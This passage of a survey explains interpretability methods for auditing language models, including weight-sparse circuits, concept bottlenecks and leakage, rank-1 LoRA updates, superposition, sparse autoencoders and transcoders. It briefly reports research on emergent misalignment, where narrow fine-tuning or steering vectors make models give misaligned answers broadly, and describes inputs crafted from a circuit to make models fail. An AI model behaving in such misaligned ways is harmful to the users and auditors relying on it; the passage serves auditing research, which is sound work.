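The bracket-counting circuit chooses between one closing bracket and two, and its simplified form has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Researchers used the circuit to predict that the model would fail on long lists.

The network writes a signal into three entries of the residual stream at each opening bracket, and an attention head in layer 2 combines these entries. This head gives every token nearly equal attention, so its output is the average of the signal over the text so far. A head in layer 4 makes the double closing bracket more likely only when this average exceeds a threshold.

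As an example with invented numbers, suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list has two opening brackets. After 10 tokens the average is 0.2, so the model correctly outputs two closing brackets. After 40 tokens the average has dropped to 0.05, so the model incorrectly outputs one.

Gao and colleagues derived two attacks from this mechanism. One used long lists, and the other put unmatched opening brackets into a comment before a flat list, which should inflate the average. Both attacks worked, and the long lists fooled the complete model as well as the pruned circuit. The failures tracked the strength of the averaged signal.

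The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is the best example so far of sparse training helping an audit, because the researchers used a circuit in one model to decide what to try on other models whose internals they had not read. The result does not show that the dense models also average brackets, since they could fail for another reason. An auditor who routinely varied the length of test inputs might have found the failure without the circuit. But code can be varied in many ways, and the circuit helped the researchers choose two that worked.

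Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share many mechanisms. They found that the two kinds of model make bad predictions on largely the same tokens, with a correlation similar to the correlation between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is only weak evidence of shared mechanisms, because models can predict the same tokens badly while processing them differently.

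Other researchers have tested the sparse models without choosing tasks in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found reliable short descriptions for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% or less in two dense ones. However, Drori has questioned, based on a replication, whether the circuits are faithful.

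### Keeping only a few neurons active

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models with sparse activations rather than sparse weights. Each MLP layer keeps only the K largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero. The researchers designed the models partly as a testbed for other interpretability methods.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Every model has five layers, a residual stream of 256 entries, and 256 × M neurons per layer, where M is a width multiplier. The models cover seven values of M from 1 to 64 and five settings of K: 8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit.

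They then measured how well short descriptions predict which passages activate a neuron. For each of 100 random neurons, a language model read the passages that activated the neuron most and wrote a description. Using only this description, it had to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Description score |
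|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dense model | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Extra width alone raised the score only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the limit on active neurons. The researchers themselves also examined 20 random neurons from the sparse model, and each appeared to have a specific meaning, such as verbs for planning, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Like the SoLU test, however, the scores provide little information about weak activations, because the passages that activated a neuron were sampled in proportion to how strongly they activated it.

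Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind individual predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. It kept about 95% of that probability with only 11 neurons left on. When only those 11 were switched off, the probability fell to a fifth of its original value. The 11 include neurons that respond to words in the prompt, one that tracks the character's hunger and several that promote verbs. Across 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach 95% of the original probability, and one prompt fell short of that level even with 50.

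Some of these circuits are incomplete. For a prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons were enough to produce the prediction, but the model kept about 90% of the original probability without them, so other neurons must be able to produce it too. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they do not explain what the attention heads do. Each circuit accounts for one prediction on one prompt, whereas a circuit from Gao and colleagues has to work on every prompt in a task. The median of 12 neurons is therefore not comparable with the 12 nodes of the quotation-mark circuit.

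### The price in width

A limit on active neurons makes predictions worse, but a wider layer can make up for it. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula for the final loss L to their 35 models:

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and doubling the number of active neurons, K, lowers it by about 1%. The exponents give the width needed to compensate for a smaller K.

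1. The loss stays the same as long as M^0.038 × K^0.015 stays the same.
2. M must therefore grow in proportion to (1/K)^(0.015/0.038), which is about (1/K)^0.4.
3. Going from K = 64 to K = 8 divides K by 8, so the width must grow by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3.

If the two exponents lie at opposite ends of their 95% confidence intervals, the factor could be as low as 1.9 or as high as 3.0.

This is a modest sacrifice for an eightfold reduction in active neurons, but both models in the comparison are already sparse. Going from a dense model to a sparse one requires a larger sacrifice. In the table above, the sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match a dense model with 1,024, eight times as many. Very wide, sparse layers also waste neurons. At K = 8, 3.5% of the neurons were almost never active when M was 32, and 22.9% when M was 64.

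The formula was fitted to tiny models trained on children's stories, all with the same random seed. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that such models mostly learn surface patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions. A model that also has to represent chemistry, law and several programming languages may need many more neurons active at once, and the formula can't be used to predict how many. The fit is a reason to train a larger model of this kind, but it isn't enough to estimate what a frontier model would lose by being sparse.

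Widening a layer also takes more compute, because keeping the eight largest activations normally requires calculating all of them first. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) avoids this with a small gating network that selects neurons before the layer computes them. The compute needed for selection grows only with the square root of the number of available neurons. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, replacing the MLP layers with this design improved predictions for the same training compute. The largest models used fewer than 0.1% of their MLP parameters on each token.

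Activation sparsity may therefore require no extra compute, or even save some. Schug studied interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, so we don't know whether these larger models are also easier to interpret. In the four-layer model, tokens with similar roles, such as character names, tended to activate similar sets of neurons.

### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run.

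A model with few nonzero weights needs little arithmetic in principle, but current chips cannot exploit this. Graphics processors are fast because they move blocks of numbers and multiply them in specialised units. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, the chip must either multiply blocks that are almost entirely zeros or use its slower units. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built hardware could not close the gap, because it would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place.

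Training is also inefficient. The procedure must compute updates for all the weights before it can select the largest, so much of the computation remains dense. Many neurons also stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce some of this waste, but they do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

Sparse training is expensive, and Gao and colleagues could not scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Even in smaller models, the circuits for harder tasks contain nodes with several meanings. Wider models might solve this, or networks may benefit from a little superposition that sparse weights alone cannot remove. The researchers also consider the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

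A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still listed both the compute and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as obstacles. Other researchers have adopted the training method with milder restrictions. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports experiments on models with about 416 million weights, trained to choose steps in computer-checked proofs. The sparsest kept 10% of their weights (about 42 million), a hundred times the share that the sparsest OpenAI models kept.

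These costs matter because developers must accept them before auditors can benefit. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues doubted that companies would spend millions of dollars more on a model that performed no better, even if it were dramatically easier to interpret. SoLU added less than 1% to training time, whereas weight sparsity raises the cost at least a hundredfold.

Gao and colleagues accept this and instead want to build a moderately capable model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3 from 2020, that people can understand completely. Researchers could catalogue its mechanisms and then look for the same ones in frontier models. How much this would help audits depends on how many mechanisms the two kinds of model share, and the main evidence that they share any is the failure on long lists.

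### Bridges to dense models

A more direct way to learn about a dense model is to train a sparse model alongside it. Gao and colleagues connect the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. The researchers train for accurate conversion, and they also train hybrid networks, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through, to make the same predictions as the dense model.

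An auditor could then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change its activation and use the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this on a pair of four-layer models. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and shifted the sparse model's representation of the mark towards "single". When they applied this change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a node that distinguishes lines ending in a colon, such as "while True", from lines like "return True". The dense model's probability of writing a colon also rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single mark had in the first test.

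These are two hand-picked nodes in a very small model, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Bridges also weaken one of the main arguments for sparse training. As Gao and colleagues point out, each bridge is effectively a sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's activations as its code. An explanation of the dense model therefore still depends on a learned translation, which an auditor has to check for accuracy.

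Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals, but they have not yet tried it. This could help an auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour and wants to know how it works. It would be much less useful for finding behaviours nobody suspects, because somebody must choose the cases first.

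### Making an existing model sparse

Developers can also train a dense model and then make part of it sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made attention sparse in GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B.

In a normal attention head, each token takes in at least a little information from every earlier token. Draye and colleagues gave each of these links a gate that can shut it completely. Further training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a chosen target. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is under the target and eases when it goes over. The method therefore finds roughly how sparse the attention can become at a given level of performance, without anyone having to fix the number of links in advance.

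GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B 0.44%. In GPT-2, this is far less than one link per token in each head. The researchers allowed the loss to rise slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B. The increase means that OLMo-7B gives the correct next token about 4% less probability, but it largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

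Circuits also became smaller. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Across their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. For example, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to repeat a sequence of letters, and the sparse version needed 9. Most of those heads followed a recognisable copying pattern, in which each token attends to one token a fixed distance before it.

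Sparse attention also made it easier to see how one feature influences another. When GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", features for "large" affect the answer through attention heads. Five heads carried 80% of this effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Computing a graph of these influences took minutes instead of hours because the researchers could ignore every closed link.

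The method works at a much larger scale than weight-sparse training, but it restricts less of the model. The MLP layers stay dense, so their neurons may be as polysemantic as before. Draye and colleagues warn against treating the sparse circuits as complete explanations. The further training also changes the model. The 9 heads explain how the sparse GPT-2 repeats letters, but the original may still use 61. This is no problem if the developer releases the sparse version, but an auditor investigating the original cannot assume that the simpler circuit applies to it.

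Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to stay closer to the original. They approximate each dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This inserts intermediate units between the layer's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs, specified by A, and writes to a few outputs, specified by B. An auditor can switch these units off one at a time, as with neurons. The procedure picks A and B so that their product gives nearly the same results as W on typical activations. It gives little weight to errors on inputs the model rarely encounters.

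The fitting needed less than 1% of the data that rival methods used to train their replacements. At the same accuracy, the circuits had fewer active connections on tasks in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B. In the larger models, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix at a time. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, where errors built up, so they had to retrain the nonzero values. For an auditor, the accumulated errors matter most on unusual inputs, because the fit gives those the least weight and hidden behaviour may appear only on them.

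## The case for limiting a network to a few dimensions

A sparse network can still have thousands of units, and a different handful of them may matter on each input. Another way to simplify an audit is to make one layer so narrow that an auditor can read all its values for every input. If only ten numbers pass from the first half of a network to the second, everything the second half does depends on those ten numbers. The auditor then has to check whether the numbers are right and whether the answer follows sensibly from them.

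### Concept bottleneck models

A narrow layer is easiest to read if each of its neurons represents a named concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks of this kind to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. They shrank one layer of an ordinary image network to ten neurons, each of which estimates a quantity that radiologists use, such as the narrowing of the joint space or the presence of bone spurs. During training, they penalised any difference between a neuron's activation and a radiologist's rating of the same quantity. The second half of the network calculates the grade from these ten estimates alone.

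Suppose, using invented numbers, that the second half adds 0.6 times the narrowing score to 0.5 times the bone spur score. Both scores are 2, so the grade is 2.2. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and realises that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She sets that score to 0, and the grade falls to 1.2. This corrects the answer and shows her that the spur accounted for one grade. The real model uses a small three-layer network instead of the sum, but she could correct it in the same way.

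Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's estimates with the recorded ratings. Replacing the estimates for two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Corrections only show how the model works, which may differ from how knees work. If swelling were one of the concepts, a lower swelling score might lower the predicted grade, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

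Networks with the bottleneck lost little accuracy on these tasks. On the X-rays, the best concept models had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The second task was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The concept model got 19.9% of the birds wrong when the researchers trained its two halves together and 24.0% when they trained them separately. The ordinary network got 17.5% wrong.

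A narrow layer can even help when data are scarce. One version of the X-ray model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. Koh and colleagues explain this with an idealised case in which all the relationships are linear. With many training examples, the bottleneck model's avoidable error, as a share of the ordinary model's, is at most

((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

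Here k is the number of concepts, d the number of inputs, σ_C² the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² the noise in the answers. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concept noise a tenth of the answer noise, the bound is 0.11/1.1, or one tenth. The advantage disappears if the concept ratings are much noisier than the answers.

### Concept layers in language models

A language model needs to represent far more than the ten quantities that may be enough to grade a knee. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, started with the easier problem of sorting texts into categories. They had ChatGPT list between 208 and 476 concepts for each of four datasets, then trained a layer with one neuron per concept on top of an existing language model. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary model's on every dataset.

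In one case study that resembles an audit, researchers deleted the concept "overpriced" from a model that classifies restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative. This changed the model's classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about prices.

However, the high accuracy depends on a questionable step. Sun and colleagues first scored every text automatically for every concept, then set a score to zero if the concept came from the list for a category other than the text's correct one. This puts information about the correct answer into the concept labels. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about prices counts as not overpriced. The neuron may then detect something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". Without this step, accuracy was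 about 1 to 5 points below the ordinary model's, which may be a fairer estimate of how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

For models that write text, Sun and colleagues concede that no list of concepts is enough. They added a concept layer to Llama3-8B, with as few as two concepts, and placed a second layer of unnamed neurons beside it. To stop the second layer from duplicating the concepts, they trained it so that a classifier could not recover them from its output. With this training, turning up one of 14 topic neurons made the model write about that topic 76% of the time, compared with 21% without it. The model's text was usually less predictable to another language model, a rough sign of lower fluency, though the researchers consider the difference small.

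The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 1.35 trillion tokens with more than 33,000 named concepts extracted from millions of documents. The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters. On benchmarks, the model comes within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In experiments spanning a thousandfold range of compute, the penalty from adding the concept module stayed small and did not grow with scale.

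Steerling-8B is hardly low-dimensional, since models of its size typically have a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions. Besides named concepts, it has a channel for unknown concepts and a remainder that belongs to neither group. The contributions from these parts add up exactly to the output, so an auditor can calculate how much of a prediction came from named concepts. Madsen and colleagues found that this share rises with scale. The rest is more worrying in an audit, because a behaviour that nobody thought to label is likely to be there.

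*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes models that learn their own concept dimensions at several layers. This avoids the need for a list of concepts, but someone then has to work out what each dimension means.

### Leakage

A named neuron can carry information that has nothing to do with its name, a problem called leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the presence of fur and a tail doesn't distinguish them. But the first half of the network could output 0.91 for fur and 0.89 for tail when the picture shows a cat, and the reverse for a dog. The second half could then identify the animal by which number is larger. An auditor would find both concept scores correct and would wrongly conclude that the network had identified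 the animal by its fur and tail.

Leakage occurs even when nothing in training rewards it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. There were no fours or fives in the data, so both concepts were always false and the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

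The scores were informative because each one depends on how far an image is from the boundary between, for example, "4" and "not 4". A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher score than one that looks nothing like it. The "is a 4" score therefore correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone distinguished odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

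An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a network was trained to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but its bottleneck had neurons for only the first two. They measured the probability that the network ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network using only the signs of the first two numbers would have to rank a quarter of such pairs by chance, so it should score 0.875. The jointly trained network scored 0.999, so its two neurons must have also carried information about the third number.

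Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found the same on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. Predicting the grade from a radiologist's true rating of that concept gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 with all ten concepts. The single neuron named after one symptom evidently encoded most of the information about the grade.

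Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each concept in the bird model. The "wing pattern" neurons responded to the whole bird, and the "leg colour" neurons did not respond to the legs. The researchers acknowledge that the mapping methods may be unsuitable. The training labels are another likely cause, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A network can then get leg colour right by recognising the species from any part of the picture. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation with experiments showing that concepts can depend on the right parts of an image if the training data don't always present the same concepts together.

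### Attempts to stop it

One way to reduce leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1, which removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.89, but this usually lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues give two reasons. The list of concepts may leave out something the task needs, and the network usually predicts each concept separately, so it cannot use the fact that an animal with fur will not have scales. They therefore add a few unnamed binary concepts and predict the concepts in sequence, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. With these changes, the rounded models became about as accurate as leaky ones, and corrections worked better.

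They also propose a score for how complete a list of concepts is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The score divides the information that the concepts c provide about the answer y by the information that c and the input x provide together. It is 1 if the concepts contain everything relevant and 0 if they contain nothing relevant, as when a classifier has to tell cats from dogs by "fur" and "tail". An auditor can infer from a low score that an explanation in terms of the named concepts leaves out most of what matters.

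Neither repair is complete. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded scores can leak, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts together encode a lot about an image. Unnamed concepts make an auditor's corrections less effective. If a radiologist deletes a bone spur but an unnamed neuron also encodes it, the grade may not change. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a form of leakage, but notes that models without them can be much less accurate.

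Leakage is hard to notice because it does not reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that identified men by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage directly by comparing how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the concept's true value reveals. The excess was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a variant that represents concepts as probability distributions. An energy-based variant scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. An auditor should therefore check that a model uses its concepts before trusting a low leakage score.

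### Reading a small update

Developers can also limit how much further training changes a model. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α controls the size of the change. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the update adds α × (a·x) × b to the matrix's output. The direction b is always the same, so for any token, the update's effect on that output depends only on one number, a·x. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, training adjusts 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

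An auditor can record these numbers to study what training taught a model. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) did this with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained rank-1 updates on 1,000 reasoning problems with worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The table compares the result with a model in which training could change every weight.

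| Test | Original model | Rank-1 updates | All weights trained | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The researchers adapted 448 matrices, using one direction for each, so the gains do not show what a single direction can do. The 192 directions in the MLP layers mattered most. Without them, the model did worse than the original on one of the three tests.

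The 448 numbers are much easier to survey than 32 billion weights, but most are hard to interpret. A language model rated 22% of them as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons. One responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. When Ward and colleagues translated the 448 numbers into about 2,000 sparse features, the share rated as having one clear meaning rose to 62%, so the original numbers seem to mix several meanings. They also tried to confirm the interpretations by adding the corresponding directions to the model's activations, but saw no noticeable effect until they used more than 50 times the normal strength. They call these results inconclusive.

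A small update probably selects abilities that the original model already has. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes, in a version of Qwen2.5 with 8 billion parameters. The model then solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A method for solving such problems would not fit in 26 bytes. An auditor who reads an update this small may learn what training switched on, but the mechanism is still in the billions of frozen weights.

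Auditors would especially like to be able to interpret updates that make a model misbehave. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on medical, financial or sports examples gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts from other areas. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers can produce the effect without training the target model, by averaging the change in activations that narrow fine-tuning causes and adding the resulting vectors, one per layer, to the target model as it runs. A few directions are therefore enough to cause broad misalignment, but this does not show how much of the fine-tuned model's own misbehaviour depends on them.

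The directions may also be unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on superficial properties of the training data, such as answer length, and found little evidence of a stable internal signature. An auditor also cannot assume that a low-rank update resembles the result of ordinary training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-32B, low-rank updates of every size raised the reading on a misalignment probe, while training all the weights lowered it in all four runs. On a second probe, however, the low-rank updates also lowered the reading, so the difference may be one of degree.

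### Five features in two dimensions

The main objection to narrow layers is that they may force a network to mix features together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It compresses a list of features x into a narrower layer, h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the narrow layer. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each direction, and the constants b can subtract small unwanted values.

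"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained on five features with a two-dimensional layer. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of cos 72°, or 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.81. If b is zero and every direction has length 1, the network reconstructs the following values.

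| Features active, each at strength 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the reconstruction is nearly right. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and setting b to −0.31 would remove the two false readings of 0.31, but it would also reduce the correct value to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening the direction vectors.

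The last row is much worse, because features 1 and 3 are active but the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. No choice of b can fix this, because the directions for features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction for feature 2. The two numbers in the narrow layer are the same as if only feature 2 were active, at strength 0.62, so neither the rest of the network nor an auditor can distinguish the two cases. The network tolerates such errors because they are rare. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, two or more are active on only about 8%.

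An auditor who reads the two numbers separately does no better. If the first axis points along feature 1, its value is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4, so it responds to all five. The choice of axes is also arbitrary, because rotating every direction in the layer by the same angle changes the numbers on each axis but leaves WᵀW and the network's behavior unchanged.

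Nothing in this network gives its axes meaning. Concept labels would, but they are not enough if the task needs more features than the layer has neurons. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network with two labelled neurons on a task that needed three facts, and the network mixed the third in with the other two. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which revisits the toy model, notes that directions need not overlap if the layer has at least as many neurons as represented features.

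Knee grading comes close to meeting this condition. Margeloiu and colleagues found that a model given the true values of all ten concepts had a typical error of only 0.16, so the grade depends on little else. A model that writes text on any subject needs far more than ten features. The toy example is a reason to give such a model a wider layer, because each of the example's five features could have had its own axis if the layer had five dimensions instead of two.

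## The case for translating dense activations into a sparse code

An auditor can separate five features that share two dimensions by using a second network to translate the model's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The model can stay dense and doesn't have to be retrained with a wider layer, so it keeps its full ability, its developer pays nothing extra to train it, and the method works on models that already exist. But the auditor has to rely on a translation that may lose or distort some of what the model computes.

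### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use the following version:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the model's activation vector, z is the sparse code and x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder W_enc scores every dictionary entry, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of the decoder W_dec are the directions, and the vector b is a learned offset.

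For example, suppose the dictionary holds the five directions of the toy model's pentagon, the encoder uses the same directions, b is zero and k is 1. Feature 1 is active at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.5, which gives the activation vector (1.15, 0.48).

1. The encoder takes the dot product of this vector with each direction. The scores are 1.15, 0.81, −0.65, −1.21 and −0.10.
2. TopK keeps the 1.15 and sets the other four to zero.
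3. The decoder multiplies the first direction, (1, 0), by 1.15 and returns (1.15, 0).
4. The loss is the squared distance between (1.15, 0.48) and (1.15, 0), or about 0.23.

The code contains the stronger feature but not the weaker one. Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and offset to minimize this loss on average, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

An SAE can describe an activation incorrectly even when its loss is small. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 active together at equal strength produce the same activation as feature 2 alone, so the SAE marks feature 2 as active even though it is absent, and the loss is zero. Such exact coincidences should be much rarer in real layers, where directions overlap less.

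For GPT-4, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on 40 billion tokens. At a fixed k, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Without countermeasures, as many as 90% of the entries stopped activating during training, but only 7% did in the GPT-4 dictionary. Instead of TopK, older SAEs use a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations. This penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero.

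Researchers usually call the dictionary entries features, although it is disputed whether they match the features the model itself uses. Training doesn't label the entries, so their meanings have to be inferred. One way is for a person or a language model to read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and guess what they have in common. Another is to look at which output words the entry's direction makes more likely. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes this second method as more promising for controlling a model's text.

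### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point, but not how a layer turns one representation into the next. If an auditor puts one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, thousands of nonlinear neurons lie between the two codes. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one depends on everything else in the input, so an effect measured on one prompt may not hold on another.

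Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the layer itself. Their transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but its target is different. An SAE has to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder receives the MLP layer's input and has to reproduce the layer's output:

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

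The last term penalises the sum of the feature activations z, with λ setting how strongly.

Each feature reads from the residual stream along one direction (its encoder vector) and writes to it along another (its decoder vector). The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. If the dot product is 0.4, the earlier feature contributes 1.2 when its activation is 3 and 0.2 when its activation is 0.5. The activation changes from prompt to prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends.

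An auditor can use the fixed part without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one GPT-2 feature's encoder vector by the vector for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames. This is a step towards prediction as well as tracing. However, the fixed connections belong to the transcoder, so they describe the MLP layer only as far as the transcoder matches it.

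Transcoder features were about as readable as SAE features. Researchers examined 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph links such features to explain a single output. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of their own MLP layer and all later ones. The method has four steps.

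1. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had on this prompt. As *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, explains, all effects of one feature on another then become linear, so they can simply be added up.
2. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature and input token on every later feature and on the scores of the possible next tokens. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* also includes "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
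3. Start from the output and work backwards, keeping only the strongest contributors at each step.
4. Change some of the features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

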